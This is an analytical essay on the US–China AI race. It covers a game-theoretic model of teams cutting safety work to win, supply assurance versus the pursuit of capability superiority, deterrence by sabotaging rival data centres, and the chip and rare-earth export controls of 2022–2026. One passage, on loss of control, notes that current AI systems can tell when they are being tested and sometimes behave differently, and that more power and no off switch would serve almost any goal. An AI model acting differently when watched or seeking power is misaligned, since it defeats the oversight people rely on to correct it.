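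Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the others. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking, so when it is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

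The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing its own safety level alone. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

*s = µ / (en)*

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

If two states with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both begin with complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected benefit of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.82, its chance of winning rises to 66 percent and its expected benefit to about 0.54. The other then has reason to cut as well, and they go on until both reach 0.5. At that point, cutting safety by another 0.01 would raise a state's chance of winning by one percentage point, a gain of 0.005 because its AI works half the time. The state would also lose 0.005, because it wins half the time and its AI would be 0.01 less likely to work. Each state's expected benefit is now 0.25, half of what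 it was when both were careful, and the chance of a disaster is 50 percent.

The formulas in the model give the following chances of disaster when *µ* = 1:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two states, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five states, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because a state that knows it is weak will cut safety to make up for it. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*. With *e* at 1, a state that is only 0.1 ahead takes almost no precautions, while one that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6.

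More competitors usually raise the risk too. Snidal found that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, but the effect is reversed in this race because only one competitor can win. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough. Extra teams then make the race safer, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

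Armstrong and colleagues' result on information has limits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Both results can be right, because the teams in the older model cannot bargain, and a bargain to slow down depends on each side being able to see what the other is doing. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder agreements.

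### What assured inputs change

Suppose both states in the example receive a supply guarantee, and neither knows the other's capability or its own. If the guarantee adds the same amount to each state's capability, both still choose a safety level of 0.5, since only the difference between their scores decides who wins. If it helps the weaker state more, and so narrows the range of capabilities from 1 to 0.6, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of a disaster rises to 70 percent. Safety falls because cutting corners is more likely to decide a closer contest.

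A guarantee also makes racing cheaper. In the original example, the race is worth 0.25 to each state, while staying out and letting the other win is worth nothing. If the inputs for a serious attempt cost 0.3, a state would lose by entering against a rival that was already committed, so it would stay out, and the rival could build its AI alone with every precaution. If a guarantee cuts the cost to 0.1, both states enter, and the chance of a disaster rises from zero to 50 percent.

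A guarantee makes this race safer only if it makes losing less bad. Part of a state's enmity may be the fear that the winner will cut it off. If a guarantee removed that fear and lowered *e* from 1 to 0.6, both states would choose a safety level of 0.83, and the chance of a disaster would fall to 17 percent. This large improvement depends on the winner keeping its promise after it has won, when the loser may have no way to enforce it.

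*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) studies the price of computing power. If all competitors pay the same price, cheaper computing power lowers safety when safety is more sensitive to spending on safety than to spending on performance. Otherwise it can raise safety. In the same model, a large enough subsidy to one competitor, the opposite of assuring everyone's supply, can let that competitor both win and be careful.

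### Cutting safety work

Companies already behave somewhat like the teams in the model. Brundage notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do. He also finds that outside testing of new models had shrunk to days or weeks by 2025, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the closure of safety teams at major laboratories as a sign that they are choosing speed. That is weaker evidence, since a company can close a team for other reasons.

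States could increase or reduce the pressure on these companies. Rendall and colleagues report that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. For comparison, before the first atomic test some scientists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

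Much depends on how leaders compare a disaster with defeat. Suppose a government values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and a disaster at −9. On the model's scale, where a disaster is 0 and victory is 1, defeat is 0.9, so *e* is only 0.1. Two such governments that did not know each other's capabilities, or their own, would both choose complete safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly models two states that can either race or pause, and calculates how high the costs must be before a pause is in each state's own interest.

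### Preventive action

A state that expects to lose the race may take preventive action, meaning sabotage or war begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, had proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would attack a rival over AI. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not end the rival's programme. And since both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, it is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless. They think the danger would grow if one side's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. The other side might then risk nuclear war, as the United States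 did in the Cuban missile crisis. The race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

In a paper reported by Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, argues that the United States should consider attacking Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI. The French site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, quotes him as calling this the most dangerous option and the likeliest to lead to war. His paper is not US policy, but it shows that some people in Washington now take the idea seriously enough to discuss it.

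China may have less reason to attack. Mueller suggests that it could be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. A strike would destroy the research it hoped to steal. If he is right, the poor security that worries Brundage makes a Chinese attack less likely, and an American lead would be more dangerous if nobody could copy it.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

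Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of preventive action could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. A state that tries to build a superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it, so they will try to disable the project. They would start by spying on it. They might then secretly corrupt the training data so that the finished model performed poorly, or openly attack the cooling and power systems with cyberweapons. They would use missiles only late in the escalation. Since every state knows this, none should expect to complete such a project.

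The theory works only if AI projects stay vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think they will, because a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still be open to hackers and disloyal staff. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that cyberattacks would be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same three authors, warns that if projects became hard to sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

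Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. But they also want companies to guard their models against theft, and security that stops thieves would also stop some saboteurs.

The threat may also restrain the two sides unequally. Mueller observes that a losing state might gladly sacrifice its own AI programme to destroy the leader's. The leader could threaten to retaliate by other means, but such threats are hard to believe when an attack is small, and of little use when nobody can prove who carried it out. Each side might then try one deniable attack after another until one caused a crisis.

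To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would respond to each kind of threat, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that can distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary AI services. Mueller replies that a clear red line also shows a rival how far it can safely go. Even so, *Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence is better than a race, because mutual threats slow both sides down.

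States that seek only supply assurance would also have reason to worry, since a rival could mistake their data centres for a bid to win the race. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that data centres will attract more attention from adversaries who want to harm their rivals. Inspections would help such a state if it could accept them, but they would also reveal how much it depended on others.

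### Where the danger lies

Rendall and colleagues describe a triple risk: a country that races may lose, may cause a war, or may win and then lose control of what it has built. Earlier arms races carried the first two risks. Loss of control is new, and it changes the argument because it threatens the winner as much as anyone else.

Rendall and colleagues' case for taking the risk of power-seeking AI seriously begins with how developers train these systems. Training rewards a system's behaviour without revealing the reasons for it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Current systems can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. More power and no off switch would help a system achieve almost any goal. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that disaster isn't certain, but in a 2023 survey 40 percent of AI researchers saw at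 least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. A race makes the problem worse by taking time and money from safety research and making it harder for the two countries to collaborate on that research.

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the strongest reply in 2024, when he argued that the United States should get well ahead so that it could slow down and make its AI safe. In the race model, a leader with a large and visible lead does take more precautions, which partly supports his argument. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed China would not attack while the United States was pulling ahead, and that Washington would then use its lead to work on safety. A country that aims for a large lead may also end up with a small one, which is the most dangerous kind in the model.

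They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence yet, and think American talk of a race could provoke it to start. They also see difficulties with a worldwide halt, because states might refuse the monitoring it would need, and better algorithms may in time let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They put more hope in sharing safety research, since no state gains if a rival loses control of its AI. The United States likewise gained nothing from badly guarded Soviet warheads, and during the Cold War it told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

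The essays in the Perry World House collection differ from this account and from one another. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long wait before AGI arrives, when governments know something is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She would rather move quickly, as long as the main governments can follow each other's progress, and she hopes AGI will then help leaders foresee how a crisis might unfold. In 2025 she assumed AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect it within a decade, in which case the wait may matter less than she feared.

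Brundage thinks the danger is speed. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, and he fears that governments will hand military decisions to systems they don't yet understand. This could cause a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and cause great damage before anyone can intervene. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that AI has already brought the United States and China close to war, and complains that the technology industry is preoccupied with imaginary catastrophes instead.

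Fearon expects the worst harm to come from terrorists and other small groups that use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. He sees little reason for an arms race between great powers, because coming second would not leave a nuclear-armed country defenceless. This is a good answer to the fear of defeat that drives a race, but it does not address the fear of losing control of AI. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI that acts against human wishes.

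Kreps and Brundage disagree mainly about whether a fast race can also be open. Kreps thinks that governments could follow each other's progress through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make states more secretive. Even if Kreps is right, the race model suggests that openness would not be enough between bitter enemies. Two states that know each other's capabilities are safer than two that know only their own when *e* is 0.5, but no safer when *e* is 1.

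## Which motive drives the United States and China?

The United States and China are the two countries with frontier AI industries, and both governments have published their goals for those industries. American officials say openly that they want to be ahead. Chinese officials write more about independence and putting AI to use, but they also promise to lead, and specialists disagree about how seriously to take that promise.

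### American aims

American export controls once followed a "sliding scale", which meant keeping competitors a couple of generations behind in certain key technologies. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, abandoned that standard, arguing in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. Under the old standard, a government whose chips were four generations ahead could allow some sales, but under the new one it always has a reason to hold China back further.

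Sullivan also had a supply motive. In the same speech, he praised the CHIPS Act, which put $52 billion into American chipmaking and research, partly to reduce reliance on foreign chips. He described a competitor, plainly China, that was determined to overtake the United States and would spend almost without limit to do it. This makes him sound like one of Grieco's defensive positionalists, who want a lead because they fear that another state will gain one.

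President Donald Trump's administration has used stronger language. Its website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, announces a "race to achieve global dominance". The introduction to its AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by Asia Times, makes a comparison with the space race. The plan's recommendations, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), start from the premise that America must have the world's most powerful AI systems.

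Much of the Action Plan, however, concerns adoption and exports. The plan says that slow adoption, especially in large organisations, is holding AI back more than any shortage of models. It asks defence and intelligence officials to compare regularly how far American, competing and hostile security services have adopted AI, which makes adoption another area in which to be ahead. It also proposes denying computing power to adversaries while selling American chips, models and applications to every country willing to join an American alliance. Such exports would keep allies from depending on China but leave them dependent on the United States. Secretary of State Marco Rubio welcomed that prospect in a statement from the White House (2025), hoping that the world would continue "to run on American technology".

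Both motives appear in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June 2026 and which covers military and intelligence uses of AI. He promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which is capability superiority almost by definition. He also promised a supply chain that nobody could sever in wartime, and ordered agencies to ensure that no company or adversary could disable an AI system on which American forces depend. He complained that earlier administrations had let those forces rely on single vendors, and told agencies to buy models from several. The US government therefore worries about losing access to AI even though the country leads in frontier AI, and part of that worry is about American companies.

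Another order from that month, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, connects cybersecurity with "global AI dominance". In September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this as the start of an era of superintelligence. The name change is weak evidence that the administration has a new aim. The June memorandum is better evidence because it gives agencies instructions and deadlines.

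### Chinese aims

China's legislature approved the country's 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. EUCLERA's English text, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and other technologies where China's supply chains are weak. It also calls for high-performance AI chips, and for hardware and software that are "independent, controllable". These are supply assurance goals because none of them requires the United States to have less. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, similarly describes policies under earlier five-year plans as attempts to make China self-sufficient in technology.

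The planners' other main concern is adoption. Under the "AI Plus" programme, the government wants AI used in factories, laboratories, schools, clinics and its own offices. An action plan of August 2025 set a goal of 70 percent penetration for AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to *China's next five-year bet on AI* by Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS. Arcesati regards these targets as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. The targets are still informative because they aren't set relative to a rival's progress, so China could reach 90 percent whatever the United States did.

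But the plan also contains the language of rivalry. The planners want China to gain the initiative in "fierce international competition" and to "seize strategic advantages" in industrial uses of AI. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports a pledge of extraordinary measures to make China a global leader in the field. Janes, a defence publisher, notes that the plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, emphasising AI and autonomous systems. The planners write only briefly about the most advanced AI, encouraging "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" and proposing feasibility studies for very large computing clusters.

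### Where the money goes

Spending is hard to divide between the two motives, though it should reveal more than official documents do. A company can train a frontier model in a data centre one month and use the same machines to serve hospitals the next. Private companies also pay for most frontier training in the United States, so total spending reflects investors' decisions as much as the government's.

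Both governments are evidently willing to spend heavily on chips made at home, but a state might want those chips either to be safe from a cut-off or to get ahead. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing plans up to 500 billion yuan, or about 60 billion euros, in additional support for its chip companies. That would come on top of the $47.5 billion chip fund of May 2024, which Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, counts as the third round of state investment in a decade. The American CHIPS Act is of a similar size.

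How China spends the money is more revealing. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments published by a Stanford University project, Charles Sun describes a Finance Ministry proposal to take 20 percent off the price of domestic products when officials compare bids for government contracts. A Chinese server priced at 120 would count as 96 and beat a foreign one priced at 100. Energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half at some data centres that use Chinese AI processors. Sun also says Zhipu AI adapted its models to Chinese chips because lucrative public contracts now effectively require it.

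Beijing is steering its companies towards weaker domestic chips, which it would be unlikely to do if it cared most about having the best model this year. It seems to be giving up some capability now in exchange for independence, although it might do the same if it expected a long race and wanted to lead later. It is also hedging. Arcesati describes a mixed policy in which companies may use foreign chips for the most advanced tasks while Huawei and others catch up.

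Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to the forum, finds that Chinese planners also want to get more out of the chips they already have. They plan to pool computing power nationally and to stop local officials from building unneeded data centres. They also want more organisations to rent from large cloud companies, which use chips more efficiently. China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. A country short of chips would do all this whether it sought assured supply or superior capability.

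American restrictions are easier to interpret. When chip factories are full, refusing to sell to China may leave more chips for American buyers. But the Action Plan also proposed controls on the components of chipmaking machines, which are hard to explain as supply assurance because they would make it harder for China to produce its own chips without adding to the American supply. Trump's decision to let vetted Chinese customers buy Nvidia's powerful H200 chip is evidence against the superiority motive, since a government that wanted the largest possible lead would have refused. Supporters argue that such sales keep China dependent on Nvidia.

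### Is China racing?

The case that China is not racing to AGI rests partly on how little its government writes about AGI. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, points out that the government's 2026 work report doesn't mention it. In the five-year plan she finds only the phrase about exploring pathways, whose Chinese term translates as "general-purpose" AI. That suggests a system with many uses more than one with a human-like mind. She concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but has not staked the country's future on it.

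Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) likewise calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". It contrasts this tone with the success of Chinese developers, who made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models in one index that March. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence yet.

Costigan may slightly understate how much attention the plan gives to AGI. The plan also lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" among its brain science projects. This is one item in a long list that includes quantum computers and polar exploration, so it hardly shows a national race to AGI, but it suggests the state is willing to fund some of the research.

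Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics sees "striking similarities" between the Chinese plan and the American one. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and use, and favour open-source AI despite the safety risks. The Chinese planners write of storming "heavily fortified positions". Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in their plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) gives the earlier figure as eleven, but the increase is large by either count.

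Sullivan's argument depends less on what the planners write. In a later Foreign Affairs article, he describes a Chinese strategy that has won roughly three-quarters of the world's battery-cell manufacturing and that Beijing is now trying to repeat in biotechnology. If China has set out to dominate one industry after another, its modest wording on AGI is weak evidence that its aims are modest. The mood of Chinese officials gives this view some support. Meicen Sun, quoted by MIT FutureTech, recalls that five years ago they still talked about catching up and not falling too far behind the United States, whereas many researchers find the new plan confident.

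Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute takes a position between the two camps. He thinks security drives the new plan more than it drove the last one, which Chinese officials drafted before the American chip controls and the boom in generative AI. They now want resilient control of the whole system, from chips and software to data and applications. If he is right, American attempts to stay ahead have strengthened China's supply motive, as the insurance calculation would predict.

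These experts disagree less than they seem to, because Costigan is writing about AGI, Chorzempa about AI policy as a whole, and Sullivan about technological leadership in general. There is strong evidence that Beijing wants independence and wide use of AI, fairly good evidence that it wants to lead in applying AI, and little evidence that it has made AGI a national goal. That may change, because a country that can't get enough advanced chips has to solve that problem first, whatever it wants afterwards.

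The evidence from 2026 changes this picture only a little. The phrase about general AI and the proposed studies of very large clusters suggest that Beijing has some interest in the frontier. But the omission from the work report, and the preference for Chinese chips even after Washington permitted sales of better ones, weaken the case that Beijing puts the frontier first. A decision to build one of those clusters for a single huge training run would be more informative than any of the documents.

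### What winning would mean

The two governments' supporters and critics also mean different things by winning. The White House's website defines the winner as the country with the largest AI ecosystem, because that country will set the world's standards. The Action Plan also aims for the most powerful systems, and the June memorandum describes the prize as a military advantage. Arcesati expects the countries that apply AI most successfully to take the lead. Foreign Affairs describes the contest as one over whose vision of the world order will prevail, which would be even harder to measure.

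A country could win by one of these standards and lose by another. Suppose one country's best model adds 100 to the output of each firm that uses it, but only a tenth of its firms do. Another country's model adds 80, and half of its firms use it. The first country has the better AI, but it gains an average of 10 per firm while the second gains 40. If the two fought with cyberweapons, the first might still have the advantage, since an army needs only one copy of the best model to start. China's emphasis on adoption could therefore make it richer without giving it capability superiority.

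### Why outsiders misread motives

Chip plants and data centres serve either motive, so foreign observers who see them have to guess which one a country has. Kot argues that observers are more suspicious when a country's government, companies and armed forces work closely together. The United States used to approve exports to China for civilian use and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen China's military. After Xi Jinping, China's leader, tied companies and researchers more closely to national security, American officials replaced controls on particular users with restrictions on the whole country.

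Sullivan's article for Foreign Affairs illustrates the perception that Kot describes. He writes that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms", so any civilian breakthrough will reach the armed forces. Charles Sun, by contrast, finds that the state makes it profitable for companies to do what it wants, rather than ordering them to build specific models or adopt particular chips. A Chinese company that appears to Washington to be following a military plan might therefore be pursuing a subsidy.

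Kot warns that his theory could encourage a false contrast between a liberal American economy and a state-run Chinese one. The June memorandum supports his warning, because in it Trump ordered "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" and wanted military and intelligence personnel to have the most advanced commercial models without delay. A Chinese official who applied Kot's test to the United States could reasonably conclude that American data centres have military uses too.

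*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, asks when states can agree to limit a technology. It considers how easily inspectors can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is built into both the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need to see a great deal. If the technology is also deeply built into both sectors, that access exposes many other secrets. AI has both problems, so a state that wanted only supply assurance might be unable to prove it without revealing more than it would accept.

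### Divided governments and interested companies

Outsiders may also be wrong to assume that a government has a single motive. Shortly after Sullivan called for the largest possible lead, his colleagues described the new chip controls much more narrowly. Kot quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who said in November 2022 that the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China", and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, who denied in April 2023 that the controls were meant to stifle China's modernisation. They may have disagreed with Sullivan or been reassuring businesses and Beijing. Sullivan later told The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast, that the aim had been to "compete like hell" while preventing this from becoming a conflict.

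In China, the clearest division is between the central government and local officials. Schaefer reports that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without enough demand or power, and that planners in Beijing now want to restrain them. A foreign analyst counting those data centres could easily have mistaken local ambition for a national push to build the most advanced AI. Company founders also have their own aims. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI, although Costigan thinks the government has made clear that pursuing it should not become China's whole approach.

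American companies have helped spread the idea of a race. Werner describes how, in the two years before August 2024, leading laboratories moved from promising benefits for all humanity to warning about what would happen if China got ahead. She thinks this helped them win public support for infrastructure and avoid unwelcome regulation, but she accepts that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic sincerely believed that AI was a winner-take-all contest. Her larger worry is that Chinese leaders also hear these warnings and may decide that they must not lose either.

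Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, finds the same language in companies' advice to the government on its Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Abiri argues that companies and politicians use the race to justify removing safety rules, but that a lead gained this way would not last. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

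The government still listens to the companies. Robles reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the White House announced an accord with the AI industry on the day of the superintelligence order, and that the vice president praised its preference for working with companies over regulating them. But the companies' influence can't fully explain the American wish for a lead. Sullivan gave his speech two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the change of message that Werner describes had barely begun. The companies probably strengthened an aim that officials already had.

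### Telling the motives apart

Some future decisions would be better evidence than today's factories and speeches:

| What to watch | Sign of supply assurance | Sign of capability superiority |
|---|---|---|
| Official targets | A fixed amount of chips or adoption | A set distance ahead of a rival |
| Use of the scarcest chips | Hospitals, factories and public services | Ever larger training runs |
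| The strongest models | Companies may publish them | The government keeps them secret |
| A rival's breakthrough | Little change while supplies are safe | More spending or new restrictions |
| A rival's access to AI inputs | No limits, except in retaliation | Limits that continue when supplies are safe |

Some of these signs have other explanations. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which a government seeking a lead would probably discourage, but Sun argues that they have a commercial reason to do so. When computing power is scarce, companies benefit from giving models away and competing on efficiency. Chorzempa adds that nothing in the five-year plan prevents them from closing their models later. An order from Beijing to close them would be stronger evidence of its motive than the companies' own decision to do so.

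Limits on a rival are stronger evidence that a country wants superiority, especially when they do nothing for its own supply. The United States already restricts China's access to chipmaking equipment in this way, though its policy on chip sales has been less consistent. China's motive is harder to judge because it has not had a dependable supply of the best chips since October 2022, so nobody has been able to see what it would do with one.

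## What happened when the United States and China restricted each other's supplies?

Since October 2022 the United States and China have each cut off inputs that the other needed, which provides a rough test of both routes to escalation. A state that fears for its supply would be expected to respond to a cut-off by building its own capacity, and to keep building after the supplier relents. A state that wants a lead would be expected to add a restriction whenever its rival finds a way around the existing ones, even if its own supply is safe. Both responses occurred, and by 2025 each government was also doing some of what was expected of the other.

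### American chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, began to require licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make advanced chips. It said China was using such chips in weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. The Netherlands and Japan also restricted exports of chipmaking machines in 2023.

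The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that exchanged data more slowly than the banned models but calculated about as fast for most AI work. In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by judging chips mainly on total processing performance, which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. Chips that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. Nvidia's H200, which does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, scores roughly 15,800.

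Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS also put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on a list that requires foreign factories to get an American licence before making chips for them. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, without which a fast AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the threshold as 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and BIS said that every stack of this memory then in production exceeded it.

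The widest extension of the chip controls never took effect. In January 2025, under the departing Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* revised them again and added a control on the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

These extensions fit Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead better than they fit worry about America's own supply, although a government that feared only Chinese weapons might have done the same. The extensions had a mixed early effect on China. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention, on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips.

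### China's mineral controls

China's government responded nine months later. In July 2023 it cited national security and announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that August, but exports resumed as officials issued licences.

China went further on 3 December 2024, the day after the American controls on memory chips. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), its notice bans exports of dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, to American military users. It also generally prohibited sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and required stricter checks on graphite.

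The damage to the American economy was probably small. A few weeks before China's ban, the US Geological Survey had estimated that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent. Some minerals also kept arriving through other countries. Reuters found that American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico jumped after the ban. Nvidia's chips were reaching China through Southeast Asia in a similar way.

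China's restrictions on rare earths, which are used in magnets for motors, missiles and disk drives, did more damage. China had reportedly withheld rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run short of magnets.

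The American government then acted as the insurance calculation predicts. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years that was well above what Chinese producers were charging. Efficiency could hardly have been the motive, and having its own magnets does not put a country ahead in AI. American officials were insuring against a loss of supply, as Chinese officials had been doing with chips.

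### The crisis of October 2025

On 29 September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to any business at least half owned by them, so that the listed companies could no longer buy through subsidiaries. Ten days later China's government announced that it would require licences to export five more rare earths. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. It would review case by case any exports for use in advanced chips or in AI with potential military uses. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign chips made with American technology.

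Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November. Neither government had to carry out its threats, because Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October. Under the truce, China suspended its October measures for a year, the United States suspended the rule on subsidiaries, and Trump reduced some tariffs. In November China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It kept its ban on sales to military users and the licensing requirements it had introduced in April 2025.

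In the truce, the two governments agreed only to postpone certain measures. Each side could hurt the other if it broke its word, but this mutual dependence did not amount to a supply guarantee. A factory owner deciding whether to invest in a gallium refinery, which might run for twenty years, had only one year of reassurance.

### The H20

Nvidia had designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rules. Its processing performance score was under 2,400, less than a sixth of the H200's, but its fast memory made it useful for running trained models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for this chip too, because of the risk that China would use it in a supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and components it could no longer sell.

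In July the administration reversed itself, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the US government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, a remark that was likely to alarm a government that wanted supply assurance.

Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security weaknesses in its H20 chip, which the company denied, and officials urged firms to avoid the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

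### The H200: permission and terms

In December 2025, after the truce, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much better chip than he had offered before and powerful enough to train advanced models. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS would now consider each application on its merits if the chip's performance score was under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was under 6,500 gigabytes a second.

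The conditions reflect both motives. To protect America's supply, a seller has to certify that exports won't delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. It also has to keep its H200 shipments to China and Macau at or below half of what it has shipped to American customers. This limit matches the two-to-one split in Waltz's example, and since American companies can also buy newer chips, the real ratio favours the United States even more. BIS said the change reflected the need to maintain American "technological superiority".

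Each shipment also has to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, even though TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the detour lets the government collect a 25 percent tariff when the chips arrive.

By May 2026, the American government had licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, each purchase also needed approval from China's main planning agency, and in July an American trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in August. The Financial Times reported that the United States allowed each company to buy up to 100,000, but Chinese officials wanted most of these chips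 to stay in Hong Kong.

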